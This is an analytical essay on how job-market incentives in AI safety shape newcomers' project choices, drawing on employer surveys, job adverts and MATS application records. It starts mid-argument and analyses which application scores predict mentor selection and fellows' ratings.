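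A longer fellowship can also help. Suppose the applicant has time for two projects, and employers care only whether they have at least one paper. Two projects like A are worth 27.2 in total, two like B are worth 28.2, and one of each is worth 30.2. The applicant therefore does one of each, with A as insurance in case B doesn't produce a paper. They would drop B altogether only if a paper were worth more than 50, compared with 10 when they had time for one project. But if employers value a second paper as much as the first, the applicant faces the original choice twice and picks A both times, so the extra time only produces more papers like A.

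Support may also need to last beyond the first risky project. *Science Utopia?* (2026), which used language models to simulate scientific careers, found that exploratory researchers were at first more likely to stay active, but lost this advantage as publication and funding results accumulated. It warns that research could gradually concentrate on topics with safer career prospects. Because the study simulated researchers, it is weak evidence about real ones.

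Giving credit for failed attempts is hard because an employer who sees no paper may not know whether the project was difficult or the applicant did very little. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) models this problem. Each researcher privately chooses how hard to work and how much risk to take. A project that produces nothing publishable suggests that the researcher took more risk, but also that they worked less. To motivate effort, the scientific community has to give larger rewards to researchers who publish than to those who don't, which discourages risk-taking. Very large rewards for major discoveries could offset this, but they would make researchers' livelihoods depend too much on luck. Researchers therefore prefer a system with smaller differences in reward and less risky projects.

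In one numerical example, the chance of a publishable result is e(1 − r), where e is effort and r is risk, both between 0 and 1. The average value of a publishable result is r. Expected scientific value is therefore er(1 − r), which peaks at 0.25 when effort is 1 and risk is 0.5. Under the reward system that researchers prefer, expected scientific value is about 0.203, nearly a fifth lower.

In the model, researchers have no reason to avoid risky projects if the community can see their effort, even if it can't see the risk. The community can then reward everyone who works hard, whatever they find. This matters for fellowships because a mentor sees how hard a fellow works and can tell an employer. Gross and Bergstrom doubt that supervisors solve the problem in universities, since supervisors there mostly reward what the wider community already values. The model also assumes that all researchers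 are equally able, while a real employer has to worry that an applicant whose project failed worked hard but wasn't good enough.

### When hiring doesn't distort the choice

Career concerns do not necessarily make people cautious. In *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility*, Lukyanov (2025) shows this in a model where failures are as visible as successes and the safe option reveals nothing about competence. In that model, a risky project can raise or lower an expert's reputation, but the average change is zero. If career prospects rise in proportion to reputation, the expert has no career reason to avoid the risk. Lukyanov also claims to show how caution changes with reputation when prospects are not proportional to it, but the proof supports only a simpler claim about whether a risk is worth taking.

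The same reasoning works for projects A and B if the employer knows which project the applicant attempted and how it went. Suppose the employer is initially 50% sure that the applicant is able. Using the success rates above, a paper from A raises this estimate to 56% and a failure at A lowers it to 25%. A paper from B raises it to 75%, while a failure at B lowers it only to 39%. The employer's estimate still averages 50% with either project, so an applicant whose prospects rise in proportion to that estimate can ignore the job market and choose B for its 9 units.

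Strong competition could push applicants towards B. If the employer interviews only people it is at least 70% sure about, a paper from B is enough to get an interview but a paper from A is not. If the threshold is 55%, A is the better choice. So a very selective employer encourages risk if it understands how difficult projects are, whereas an employer that counts papers encourages safe projects. A reviewer who spends a few minutes on each application has little time to judge difficulty, which also requires knowledge of the subject.

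A mentor may choose the question for the applicant. A mentor with a secure job needs another paper less than the applicant does, and so may assign B. But mentors can have career concerns too, especially new ones who want to attract good fellows, and applicants can choose mentors whose fellows usually publish. If a mentor assigns B, the fellow still has a 70% chance of finishing without a paper.

Finishing and publishing may also be the skill a newcomer most needs to learn. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes strong demand for people who can quickly run experiments on established research agendas. Suppose that getting a paper to publication teaches an applicant something worth s, on top of the 4 or the 9. The applicant then chooses A whenever s + V is more than 10. If s alone is more than 10, they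 would have chosen A even with no job at stake, and it would have been the right choice. The job market changes the decision only when s is below 10 and s + V is above it.

### Harm to the applicant and harm to the field

The 4 and the 9 combine learning with impact, and the split between them determines who loses when an applicant chooses A. Suppose A provides 1 unit of learning and 3 of impact, while B provides 6 of learning and 3 of impact. By choosing A, the applicant loses 5 units of learning. The field loses nothing at first, but later has a less capable researcher. Now suppose A provides 3 units of learning and 1 of impact, while B provides 1 of learning and 8 of impact. The applicant learns more from A, perhaps because it gives quicker feedback, but the field loses 7 units of impact. A fellowship that surveyed its fellows about how much they had learned would detect only the first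 problem.

The field's loss also depends on what other researchers do. The field loses little when one applicant avoids question B if another team would have answered it anyway, but the question may stay open if every newcomer avoids it for the same reason.

Unpublished failures can mislead the field even when the researchers learned a lot from them. Suppose twenty teams test a method that doesn't work, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. On average, one team will think the method works. If that team publishes and the other nineteen move on to projects that help their careers more, without publishing, readers see one paper in favour of the method and none against it.

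### Predictions

If hiring distorts the choice of project, research by job seekers should differ from other research in at least six ways, though each difference could also arise without that distortion.

| Prediction | Why hiring might cause it | What else might cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter projects | A paper that appears after the application deadline doesn't help | Beginners may learn faster from short projects |
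| Safer questions | A likely paper is worth more than an important but unlikely one | Researchers may prefer safe questions anyway |
| Topics that employers already fund | Employers recognise the topic and need people to work on it | These may be the most important topics |
| Few published null results | Writing one up takes weeks and earns little credit | A failed experiment may show only that the experiment was bad |
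| Less replication | Repeating someone else's work looks less original | New models may make old results less relevant |
| A change of topic after getting a job | The applicant no longer needs the credential | The employer may assign the topic |

The first two are especially hard to interpret. Neel Nanda's guide, *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), advises beginners to spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, without worrying about public output. It also recommends extending an existing paper as a way for them to start before they have developed research taste. Someone following this advice would do short, safe projects for reasons unrelated to employers. Scientists in general also seem to like safe ideas. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists' preferences among AI-generated ideas depended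 more on how likely the ideas seemed to succeed (coefficient 0.31) than on feasibility (0.13) or novelty (0.12).

Comparing people who need a credential with similar people who don't would be more informative. Some fellows have jobs to return to. If they choose longer and riskier projects than other fellows with the same mentor and similar experience, the job market is a plausible reason. The gap should be widest shortly before applications are due and shrink once the other fellows have found jobs.

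A programme could also start publishing null results and track which projects its fellows choose. Lukyanov predicts that more researchers would then choose risky projects, and that a smaller share of those projects would succeed because people would no longer attempt only the most promising ones. In that model, the shift is larger among people with established reputations, so a trial of newcomers alone might find a small effect.

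A change of topic after hiring is hard to interpret at AI companies, because they influence what their staff publish. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of papers and blog posts affected which projects people were willing to take on. Someone who changes topic after joining such a company may therefore be working for a different audience. Researchers who move to universities or receive long-term independent grants would be a better comparison, because they have more freedom to choose what they study next.

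## What employers say they rely on

In the earlier example, the applicant chose the safer project because a paper raised their chance of a job by 25 percentage points. That number was invented, and nobody has measured the real one. In surveys, personal accounts and job adverts, however, employers have described what they look for. Their answers seem to conflict. Leaders in one survey strongly urged applicants to publish, while hiring managers in another study trusted a colleague's recommendation more than a publication.

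### The surveys

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. Each interview lasted between half an hour and two hours. MATS Research updated the findings with Teichman's interviews in late 2025 and added governance, though with fewer interviews on that topic.

Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd surveyed 38 people who run AI safety organisations and published the answers in a short 80,000 Hours newsletter, *Survey results*. Barnes (2025) reprinted it as *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*. That title calls the respondents hiring managers, although some of them may have their staff read applications. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* covers technical, policy and communications employers, and combines their answers into profiles of imaginary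 ideal candidates.

| Study | Who answered | Form of the results | View of research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, early 2024 | 31 researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts | Anonymous summary | Papers and code help to identify people who run experiments well |
| MATS, late 2025 | 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders | Summary of interview impressions | Working together and trusted references rank above publications |
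| 80,000 Hours, 2025 | 38 heads of organisations | Newsletter | Job seekers should make their work public |
| BlueDot | More than ten hiring managers | Composite profiles | Years of experience or "a few impressive projects" can both show a track record |

None of the four sources reports how many people held each view of research output. 80,000 Hours writes that respondents "strongly emphasised" publishing, which could mean 30 of the 38 people or a dozen.

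### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

In 2024, MATS sorted researchers into three types. An Iterator runs experiments quickly and well, and uses each result to choose the next experiment. A Connector links theory with experiments to work out new research directions, and often founds an organisation to pursue them. An Amplifier understands the technical work but contributes mainly by managing people and projects, or by communicating. MATS gave Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda as examples of Iterators and Paul Christiano as an example of a Connector, but warned that few people fit one type exactly.

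At that time, nearly every kind of employer wanted Iterators. Safety teams at AI companies had a backlog of experiments to run. Most small organisations existed to pursue one Connector's ideas and had little use for a second, but they began to need Amplifiers as they approached 20 staff. Academics valued Connectors more than companies did, while funders of independent researchers wanted more proposals within a few established directions and fewer speculative ones.

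Papers are better evidence of some of these abilities than of others. MATS wrote that, of two postdocs who have spent equally long in academia, the one with many more papers or code contributions of similar quality is the better Iterator. A reader objected that one good paper can take ten times as much work as another, and that some researchers build careers by getting their names on as many papers as possible. MATS largely accepted this. Most interviewees agreed on recognising Connectors through a series of conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. Connectors also often take a long time to produce anything important. An employer who sorted applicants by publication record would therefore find plenty of Iterators, which suited most employers in 2024, but could easily miss someone capable of starting a new line of research.

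One critic complained that the 2024 study confused the people employers wanted to hire with the people the problem needed. MATS replied that the study only described existing jobs and funding, and changed the title to make this clearer. It also acknowledged that there were few opportunities for theoretical research outside the current approach to machine learning. This scarcity gives newcomers a career reason to extend established research, whether or not the field already has enough of it.

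By late 2025, employers still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations in MATS Research's second study expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experiments. Teichman added in a comment that AI companies were starting to look for a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with exceptional research taste. MATS hadn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings had held up. Ryan Kidd of MATS discussed the same shift in January 2026 in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, which links it to the growth of organisations and to coding agents that make engineering easier.

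The main safety team at Google DeepMind now allows coding agents in every engineering interview and expects most candidates who choose not to use them to fail. Such agents make a finished paper weaker evidence of its author's engineering skill.

### Publishing and references

The 80,000 Hours respondents understood publishing broadly. Barnes lists blog posts, comments, videos, tools built with AI, and projects in general. Employers need to know that an applicant can do the work and is proactive and reasonable, and public work is one of the best ways to show this.

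Teichman's interviewees relied most on their own experience of working with a candidate and on strong endorsements from colleagues with established reputations. They learned much more from these than from credentials, interviews or publications, and they could not risk a bad hire because they had little supervision to spare.

The two sources disagree partly because they asked different questions. 80,000 Hours was collecting advice for job seekers, who can start publishing right away but can't get a respected researcher to vouch for them just by deciding to. MATS asked what employers need and how they choose, so the same person could sincerely have given both answers. The 80,000 Hours respondents also recommended fellowships, including MATS, as well as going to events and getting to know people.

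Publishing and references also help at different points in the hiring process, and publishing can help an employer notice an applicant in the first place. Marius Hobbhahn applied for several AI safety jobs in 2022 and later ran hiring rounds at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. Several people and organisations had asked Hobbhahn to apply for a job or help with a project, and almost all of them mentioned a public blog post as the reason. Blog posts can therefore attract employers, but it is unclear how often they do, because people whose posts attracted nobody have less reason to write about it.

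Other employers search through people they know. In *Building a high talent density organization*, the nonprofit SaferAI criticises its own habit of advertising a job and waiting, because the best people probably won't apply. It recommends searching employees' networks and asking programmes such as MATS for names. Employers would struggle to find a newcomer with no contacts this way unless someone in the network had read their work.

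### Shortlists and interviews

To show how a project helps at the next stage, Hobbhahn compares two applicants for a job in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Both have a decent background in machine learning, share the organisation's aims and have good research ideas, but only one has completed a three-month interpretability project and published the code. Hobbhahn would find that person much easier to judge. The code is evidence of technical skill, the finished report is evidence of persistence, and applying for more of the same work suggests that they enjoy it. Hobbhahn considers this a huge advantage, even though both candidates have roughly five years of similar education.

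The example doesn't show how much the project built the person's skill and how much it revealed ability they already had. Someone who spent the same three months on unpublished experiments might be just as capable.

Neel Nanda, who selects fellows for a research group at MATS, disagreed with another part of Hobbhahn's advice, which was that applicants rejected without an interview basically aren't ready and should probably build their skills for six months before trying again. Nanda had screened many CVs and found the process "super noisy", and said it tended to favour credentials and other legible signals. He added that six months of learning might not produce anything a reviewer would notice. He sets applicants a ten-hour task and learns far more from it than from their CVs. He accepts many applicants who look mediocre on paper and rejects many who look good.

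Nanda's criticism strengthens the case for having a public project. If reviewers are quick to favour what they recognise, an applicant benefits from showing them something recognisable, even if it is poor evidence of ability. Nanda has also called good public work a newcomer's best credential. Yet *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* advises beginners to treat public output as optional while they are learning on short projects. A beginner who needs a job soon may struggle to follow both pieces of advice.

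The ten-hour task is a small piece of research. Nanda mentions in a comment on the guide that many applicants new to the subject spend a weekend on a project for it. The task's advantage over a paper is that Nanda knows roughly how long everyone had and can compare many attempts made under similar conditions. MATS applicant records give some idea of how well such tests predict later performance.

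On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic asks applicants to put any interesting independent research, thoughtful blog posts or open-source contributions at the top of their résumé. It adds that about half its technical staff had no previous experience in machine learning.

Google DeepMind's safety team reads CVs and a short note on why the applicant would fit and why they want to join. The team finds motivation especially hard to judge from a CV. It asks people whose jobs haven't visibly dealt with extreme risks from AI to explain why they want to change direction. A safety project could be evidence of interest as well as skill. Candidates who pass this stage have a short screening interview, and a fairly small number go on to about four more interviews.

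Past research comes up again in interviews. Yong and Joseph, a former fellow and a manager at Constellation, which runs the Astra fellowship, tell candidates to expect questions about what they would change in their own projects and which experiments they would add. Interviewers may also ask which problems the field neglects, then challenge the answer to see whether the candidate changes position only when the objection is good. Someone whose mentor made all the decisions may struggle with these questions.

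After 70 to 100 interviews in less than a year, Hobbhahn was surprised by how quickly a good question revealed the limits of a person's expertise. A recruiter in *New talent is coming to AI safety* similarly found on calls that some applicants couldn't discuss the jobs listed on their résumés. But interviews can't correct the mistake when a CV reviewer rejects a good researcher.

Some employers check references early. Anthropic's fellowship does so with the initial application, before technical assessments and a discussion of research. A trusted recommendation can also get someone noticed and shortlisted, and it can show what they are like to work with, which a blog post usually can't. The MATS interviewees may therefore be right that references matter more overall, even if publishing is the best thing an unknown applicant can do next.

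Someone who can get a place with a well-known mentor doesn't have to choose between a paper and a reference, since the project can lead to both. For everyone else, public work is partly a way to persuade a mentor to take them on. This puts pressure on people to produce something recognisable even earlier, when they have the least guidance on what is worth studying.

### Policy, engineering and operations

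The value of research output also depends on the job. In BlueDot's profiles, the ideal research lead is a recognised expert with publications and collaborations. The ideal engineer has written good code in demanding workplaces, and the ideal policy lead has worked with government and turned technical research into clear memos. BlueDot is describing people who can lead work on their own, so its profiles are a better guide to what a newcomer might aim for than to the requirements of a first job.

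For governance jobs, the people Teichman interviewed saw government experience as the main gap. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how officials make policy, and couldn't learn much of this from reading. Employers recommended placing fellows in congressional offices, think tanks or government agencies, which they considered far more valuable than policy projects done in isolation. A newcomer who writes a policy paper alone may therefore gain less from it than a technical researcher would from a paper of similar quality.

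Respondents to the 80,000 Hours survey also wanted policy experience, but considered one to three years plenty. Building relationships, understanding legislation and contributing to public consultations all counted as experience. A consultation response is also public written work, so experience and output can overlap.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that some government posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law or policy degree, and no research paper can substitute for these. Its author, Żurek, is less certain about policy hiring than about any other part of the job market, because the most comprehensive public source dates from 2023. Żurek's analysis of 3,654 job postings does show that policy jobs often involve research, since 414 of the 890 postings tagged as policy (about 47%) were also tagged as research.

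Engineers who add safety measures to commercial models must reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, another skill that outsiders find hard to demonstrate. According to MATS Research, AI companies fill many of these posts with their existing engineers, who already know their systems. Employers suggested that fellows practise on large shared codebases where other people review their changes, which would resemble the job more closely than writing a small repository for a paper.

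Research output matters least for operations and management jobs, where personal connections seem to be the most reliable way in. *AI safety is maturing*, a 2026 study, approached about 20 organisations and drew on seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written response. Employers said that AI had made applications so easy to write that they no longer reliably showed whether someone could think clearly. Fellowships linked to effective altruism, a movement with close ties to the field, had also become a less reliable credential. The study mostly reached governance and field-building organisations, so its findings may not hold for technical employers.

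### What adverts ask for

Formal requirements are lower than the accounts of competition might suggest. Anthropic tells applicants to its fellowship that they don't need a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers. It cares much more about their ability to do research than about their credentials. Fellows then spend four months on a project meant to produce something public, such as a paper, so they can leave with a credential they didn't need to get in.

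Anthropic's advert for fellows starting in May and July 2026 lists experience with empirical machine-learning research and a record of open-source contributions among the things strong candidates may have. For permanent jobs on its Alignment Science team, Anthropic looks for significant engineering experience and some experience contributing to empirical AI research. Neither description requires applicants to have published their results.

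Google DeepMind's adverts are similar. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires at least three years' experience in software or machine learning, some of it with research teams, and a relevant degree or equivalent experience. In *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety*, the company looks for a PhD or equivalent experience and treats papers at leading machine-learning conferences as an advantage. Such papers are also an advantage but not a requirement in *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*.

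Papers can decide who gets a job even when employers don't require them. Suppose 1,000 people, 250 of whom have papers, apply for 20 places in a hypothetical fellowship programme. The programme accepts 15 people with papers and five without. It can truthfully say that papers aren't required, but its acceptance rate is 6% for applicants with papers and about 0.7% for those without. The papers may not have caused this difference, because people who have written papers may also do better on the technical tests. Applicants who see only the results can't tell whether papers helped, and may write one just in case.

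Job adverts can encourage people to do research even when they don't mention papers. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected 69 open jobs from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were accessible to people early in their careers, meaning that the title marked them as junior or the description asked for no more than two years' experience. Another 46% had explicitly senior titles. Most of the other titles didn't indicate seniority, so some of those jobs may have been open to newcomers. Only 11 of the 69 jobs specified a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum was four. People who can't yet get a job in the field may only be able to gain relevant experience through a fellowship or their own projects.

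Żurek's job-board data can't show how much employers value papers, because the research tag records a skill the job needs, not how applicants should prove they have it. An employer could fill a research post based on a work test without looking at applicants' publications.

### Why employers' accounts may mislead

Employers can be wrong about what influences them. A reviewer with a minute to read a CV may notice a paper at a famous conference, judge everything else more favourably because of it, and later remember choosing the candidate for their independence. Employers interviewed about their hiring may also prefer to talk about research taste rather than admit that they look for familiar names.

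*New talent is coming to AI safety*, which interviewed seven people on the employers' side and 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field, found signs of this gap. Someone who matches candidates with jobs described being asked to screen for taste, judgement and a unique online presence, but employers had no shared definition of these qualities. Five people on the employers' side described questions about values that favoured applicants already familiar with the community, for instance through its events and programmes. Such questions may partly reward applicants for knowing the right vocabulary, even if employers believe they test motivation.

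Hobbhahn believes hiring in the field is mostly meritocratic, and advises applicants to focus on the skills the job needs rather than on networking. One reason is that Hobbhahn often knew the people who got the jobs and could see they were a better fit. But before learning who had been hired, Hobbhahn tended to suspect a mistake or a well-connected rival, so knowing the result may have made the decision look more obvious than it was. Nanda's confidence in the ten-hour task has a similar weakness, because nobody sees how the rejected applicants would have done in the programme.

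The organisations that publish these accounts also have their own interests. MATS connects newcomers with mentors who can recommend them, and its study found that employers want such recommendations. BlueDot ends its article by promoting its free course, which it says employers regard as a strong signal of motivation. Anthropic wants many people to apply, so it has a reason to emphasise how little they need. None of this makes the accounts false, and MATS also published complaints that three-month fellowship projects are often too short, which reflects badly on its own programme.

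Anonymity probably makes interviewees more candid, but it prevents readers from comparing what they said with whom they hired. An experiment could test what hiring managers rely on by showing them invented CVs that differ only in whether they include a paper. If managers who rank papers low still choose the CVs with papers, their choices would be better evidence than their rankings.

### Work trials and mentor evaluations

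Several employers told Teichman that they wanted better evidence about candidates. A three-month project often doesn't show whether someone is an independent researcher or works well only under close supervision, so some wanted to watch candidates for longer in realistic conditions. Others proposed four-week work trials purely to find out who could work effectively in their organisation. They expected to assess four to five times as many candidates, though less research would get done. Replacing a three-month project with four-week trials would only roughly triple the number of places, so supervisors would also have to take on more people at a time to reach that figure.

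A four-week trial may be enough to show whether a candidate writes sound code and explains results clearly. It is less likely to show whether they can choose a good research question, since they may not have time to discover that they chose a bad one. Teichman calls research taste perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to develop, so the shorter trials could speed up hiring but leave employers unsure about the quality they most want.

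Work trials can reveal weaknesses that don't show on a good CV. One organisation in *New talent is coming to AI safety* found that candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background excelled by setting priorities and using independent judgement. But trials take up applicants' time. One senior professional applying to manage a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two tests that took eight hours in total and a work trial. Trials that require several days in person are also harder for people who need a visa or already have a job.

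Employers also asked for standard evaluations from mentors. They learned little from ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". They gave much more weight to calibrated evaluations from AI safety researchers they knew, where they could tell how much a mentor's praise meant. The MATS Research study proposes that each fellow leave with a structured assessment of qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence.

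Even with a standard form, the assessments wouldn't necessarily be calibrated, since some mentors would still praise everyone. The programme could show the mentor's average rating alongside each new one. A nine out of ten would then mean much more from a mentor who averages six than from one who averages 8.8. New mentors wouldn't have a useful average yet, and fellows might avoid mentors known for low marks.

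If employers trusted these evaluations, fellows could get credit for good work on a difficult project that failed. But they would also have a stronger reason to please their mentors, so they would take on difficult questions only if their mentors rewarded it.

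## Application records: does a track record predict performance?

Employers rarely publish checks of whether the applicants who impressed them went on to do better work. MATS can partly check this because it has kept applicants' scores, mentors' choices, mentors' ratings of fellows and lists of the papers that fellows later published. MATS (2026) compared these records across cohorts 6.0 to 10.0, the last of which began in summer 2026. Application scores predicted fairly well which applicants mentors would choose, but were much worse at predicting how highly mentors would rate their fellows.

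### Who published the analysis

The analysis is a website of 31 short reports, generated on 10 May 2026 to help MATS design its selection process for autumn 2026. It has no named author but almost certainly comes from inside MATS, since it uses applicants' files and mentors' private ratings. According to MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, someone called Sanyu re-scored applications from two earlier cohorts. MATS's staff page describes Sanyu Rajakumar as the programme manager who runs its application process.

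One report mentions the kind of instruction file that Anthropic's coding agent reads, so an AI agent probably did some of the work. That may be why the text and the tables sometimes disagree, and the tables are safer to rely on. For example, when MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them, the text gives skill less weight than connections and credentials. In the table, greater skill comes first with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger résumé with 30, connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21.

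### Three stages and a formula

About 2,200 people applied to cohort 10.0. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, it had room for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Selection had three stages:

1. Applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks, such as empirical research, theory or technical governance. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard.
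2. Language models scored the remaining applications against written rubrics. On the empirical track, by far the largest, roughly the top 600 went through.
3. Applicants chose particular streams, each run by a mentor or research group. The streams reviewed their own applicants, sometimes with tests or interviews, and ranked the ones they wanted. MATS then made about 120 offers and put 63 more people on a waiting list.

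The second stage combined several scores into one number, the composite. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the formula for the empirical track:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

Technical execution is 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Before applying the formula, MATS multiplies the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matches their chosen streams, by 0.85 if it is from a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it is from a distant one.

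Composites run from 0 to 4. An applicant who scores 4 for research and 3 for everything else gets a composite of 2 + 1.05 + 0.45 = 3.5 if the research is directly relevant. If the research is from a distant area, the first term falls to 1.2 and the composite to 2.7. The formula therefore gives people who want to join a particular stream a reason to do research close to the stream's existing work. Applicants could easily have guessed that more relevant research would score higher, even if they didn't know the exact numbers.

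This formula has no separate term for publications, although they count as evidence of expertise when the model reads a résumé. In cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, human reviewers scored each applicant's publication record, research independence, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. So only data from those two cohorts can show what a publication record adds.

### Whom the streams chose

The records contain three outcomes, and something that predicts one may not predict the others. An applicant counts as selected if at least one stream ranked them. A fellow's mentor rating is an average of scores for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the field's goals. A fellow counts as having published later if MATS's tracker lists at least one paper they published after the programme.

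MATS uses a statistic called the AUC to measure how well a score predicts selection. The AUC of the composite score is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked has a higher composite than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, the AUC is 0.82 among all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track, 147 of whom a stream ranked.

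Much of this is circular, because MATS used the composite to decide who reached the last stage, and only people who reached it could be ranked. Among those 791 people, the AUC is 0.68. This is a fairer test of whether mentors agree with the composite, and it shows only moderate agreement.

MATS chose the weights in the formula by judgement. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* calculated which weights would have best predicted the streams' choices. Research skills would have counted for 57% instead of 50%, and machine-learning engineering for 0% instead of 17.5%. However, the new weights raised the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.71, and weighting all five scores equally did as well as the original formula. The zero weight for engineering is hard to interpret because that score may overlap with the software and mathematics scores.

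MATS concludes that applicants with low composites had almost no chance in the last stage, and suggests automatically rejecting the bottom 30–40% of applicants at that stage. The table in MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* doesn't support this. Streams ranked 19%, 7%, 30% and 2% of applicants in the bottom four tenths, from lowest to highest, compared with 38% in the top tenth. The bottom four tenths included about 33 of the 130 applicants whom streams ranked, so a strict 40% cutoff would have removed about a quarter of the people mentors wanted. Some of the 33 probably came through Neel Nanda's separate process, so a cutoff might not have affected them.

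The streams also differed in what they looked for. Those working on interpretability gave most weight to mathematics and research skills, while those working on ways to control untrustworthy models cared more about software engineering and soft skills. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compared each stream's ranking with the composite and found correlations from −0.60 to +0.88. Most streams ranked ten people or fewer, and with groups that small, correlations this far apart can arise by chance. The average across the 25 streams is about 0.15, so the composite was a weak predictor of how a stream ordered the people it wanted.

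MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that the number of kinds of earlier engagement an applicant listed barely predicted ranking, with an AUC of 0.53. A question that asked applicants to rank risks from AI was a better predictor. MATS compared their answers with a reference ranking, and streams ranked 15% of the fifth of applicants who agreed with it most, compared with 4% of the fifth who agreed least. This may be because better-informed applicants gave better answers, but the question also gives people a reason to learn which risks MATS considers most important.

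Many applicants seem to have used AI to write their answers. An AI-text detector flagged at least one answer from 37% of the applicants it checked, according to MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*. Streams ranked 5% of applicants whose explanation of their views on AI risks looked AI-written, compared with 10% of those whose explanation looked human. The detector makes mistakes, and weaker applicants may use AI more, so the gap doesn't show that reviewers penalized AI use.

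### Why good scores can look useless

Mentor ratings exist only for people who became fellows. This problem, called range restriction, makes application scores look less predictive than they are, because a correlation shrinks when the sample includes only people who scored well.

Take eight hypothetical applicants. The table shows their application scores and the ratings they would get if the programme accepted all of them.

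| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Rating as a fellow | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

Across all eight, the correlation between score and rating is 0.76. Suppose the programme accepts only the four with the highest scores, E to H. They are also the four with the highest ratings, so selecting by score worked perfectly. But the score doesn't predict how these four rank against each other. Among them the correlation is exactly zero, and anyone who sees only their ratings will think the score is worthless.

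If the correlation among fellows is 0.2 and their scores vary half as much as those of the whole pool, the standard correction for range restriction gives an estimate of about 0.38 for the pool. But the correction assumes that the score is equally informative at every level, and it leaves a correlation of zero unchanged, so it would fail in the example.

Range restriction also affects a rare check of the composite against an outside test. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a stream whose applicants take a five-hour research engineering task, which the two companies designed independently of the composite. MATS found a correlation of 0.05 between the composite and scores on this task. All 87 people who completed the task had already passed several rounds of selection, and the plausible range for the correlation runs from −0.17 to 0.26, so the result is only a weak reason to doubt the composite.

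### The coding test

For cohorts 7.0 to 9.0, MATS asked applicants to take a standard coding test from CodeSignal. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that the test predicted admission in all three cohorts, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. Among fellows, test scores correlated with mentors' ratings at −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

Each of these correlations is based on only 57 to 71 fellows, so any one of them could easily be off by 0.25. Their average, weighted by cohort size, is about −0.09, with a smaller margin of error of roughly 0.15, so fellows with higher test scores are unlikely to have been getting much better ratings.

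Such a result can arise even if coding skill helps with research. Suppose a programme accepts anyone whose coding and motivation scores add up to at least 10. Someone with 9 for coding needs only 1 for motivation, while someone with 3 for coding needs 7. Among the people accepted, the best coders will tend to be the least motivated, even if the two qualities are unrelated in the whole pool. The MATS records fit this pattern. The coding test correlated at −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14 with mentors' ratings of commitment to the field's goals, but much more weakly with research execution.

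MATS recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight, which makes sense if the aim is to choose between strong applicants. But the records don't show how people who can hardly code would do in the program, because MATS has presumably admitted very few of them. The test may also find people whom the composite misses. In cohort 10.0, MATS sent 14 applicants to the last stage because of their coding scores, and streams ranked five of them. Of the applicants who advanced in the normal way, streams ranked none of the 14 with the lowest composites.

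### What predicts mentors' ratings

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines all the features available from the applications, including coding scores, education and counts of skills at different levels. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, it also includes the human reviewers' four scores. The features account for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings (R²) in the three cohorts. MATS's text describes all three figures as below 25%, though two are higher.

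Even these figures are too high. A regression always fits some chance patterns in its data, and it fits more of them when there are many features and few people. These regressions seem to have used five features for cohort 7.0 and nine for the other two. The fourth column of the table gives the average R² that the same number of random features would produce, and the last column gives R² after the usual correction.

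| Cohort | Fellows | R² | From random numbers | Corrected R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 8.0 | 67 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 9.0 | 55 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

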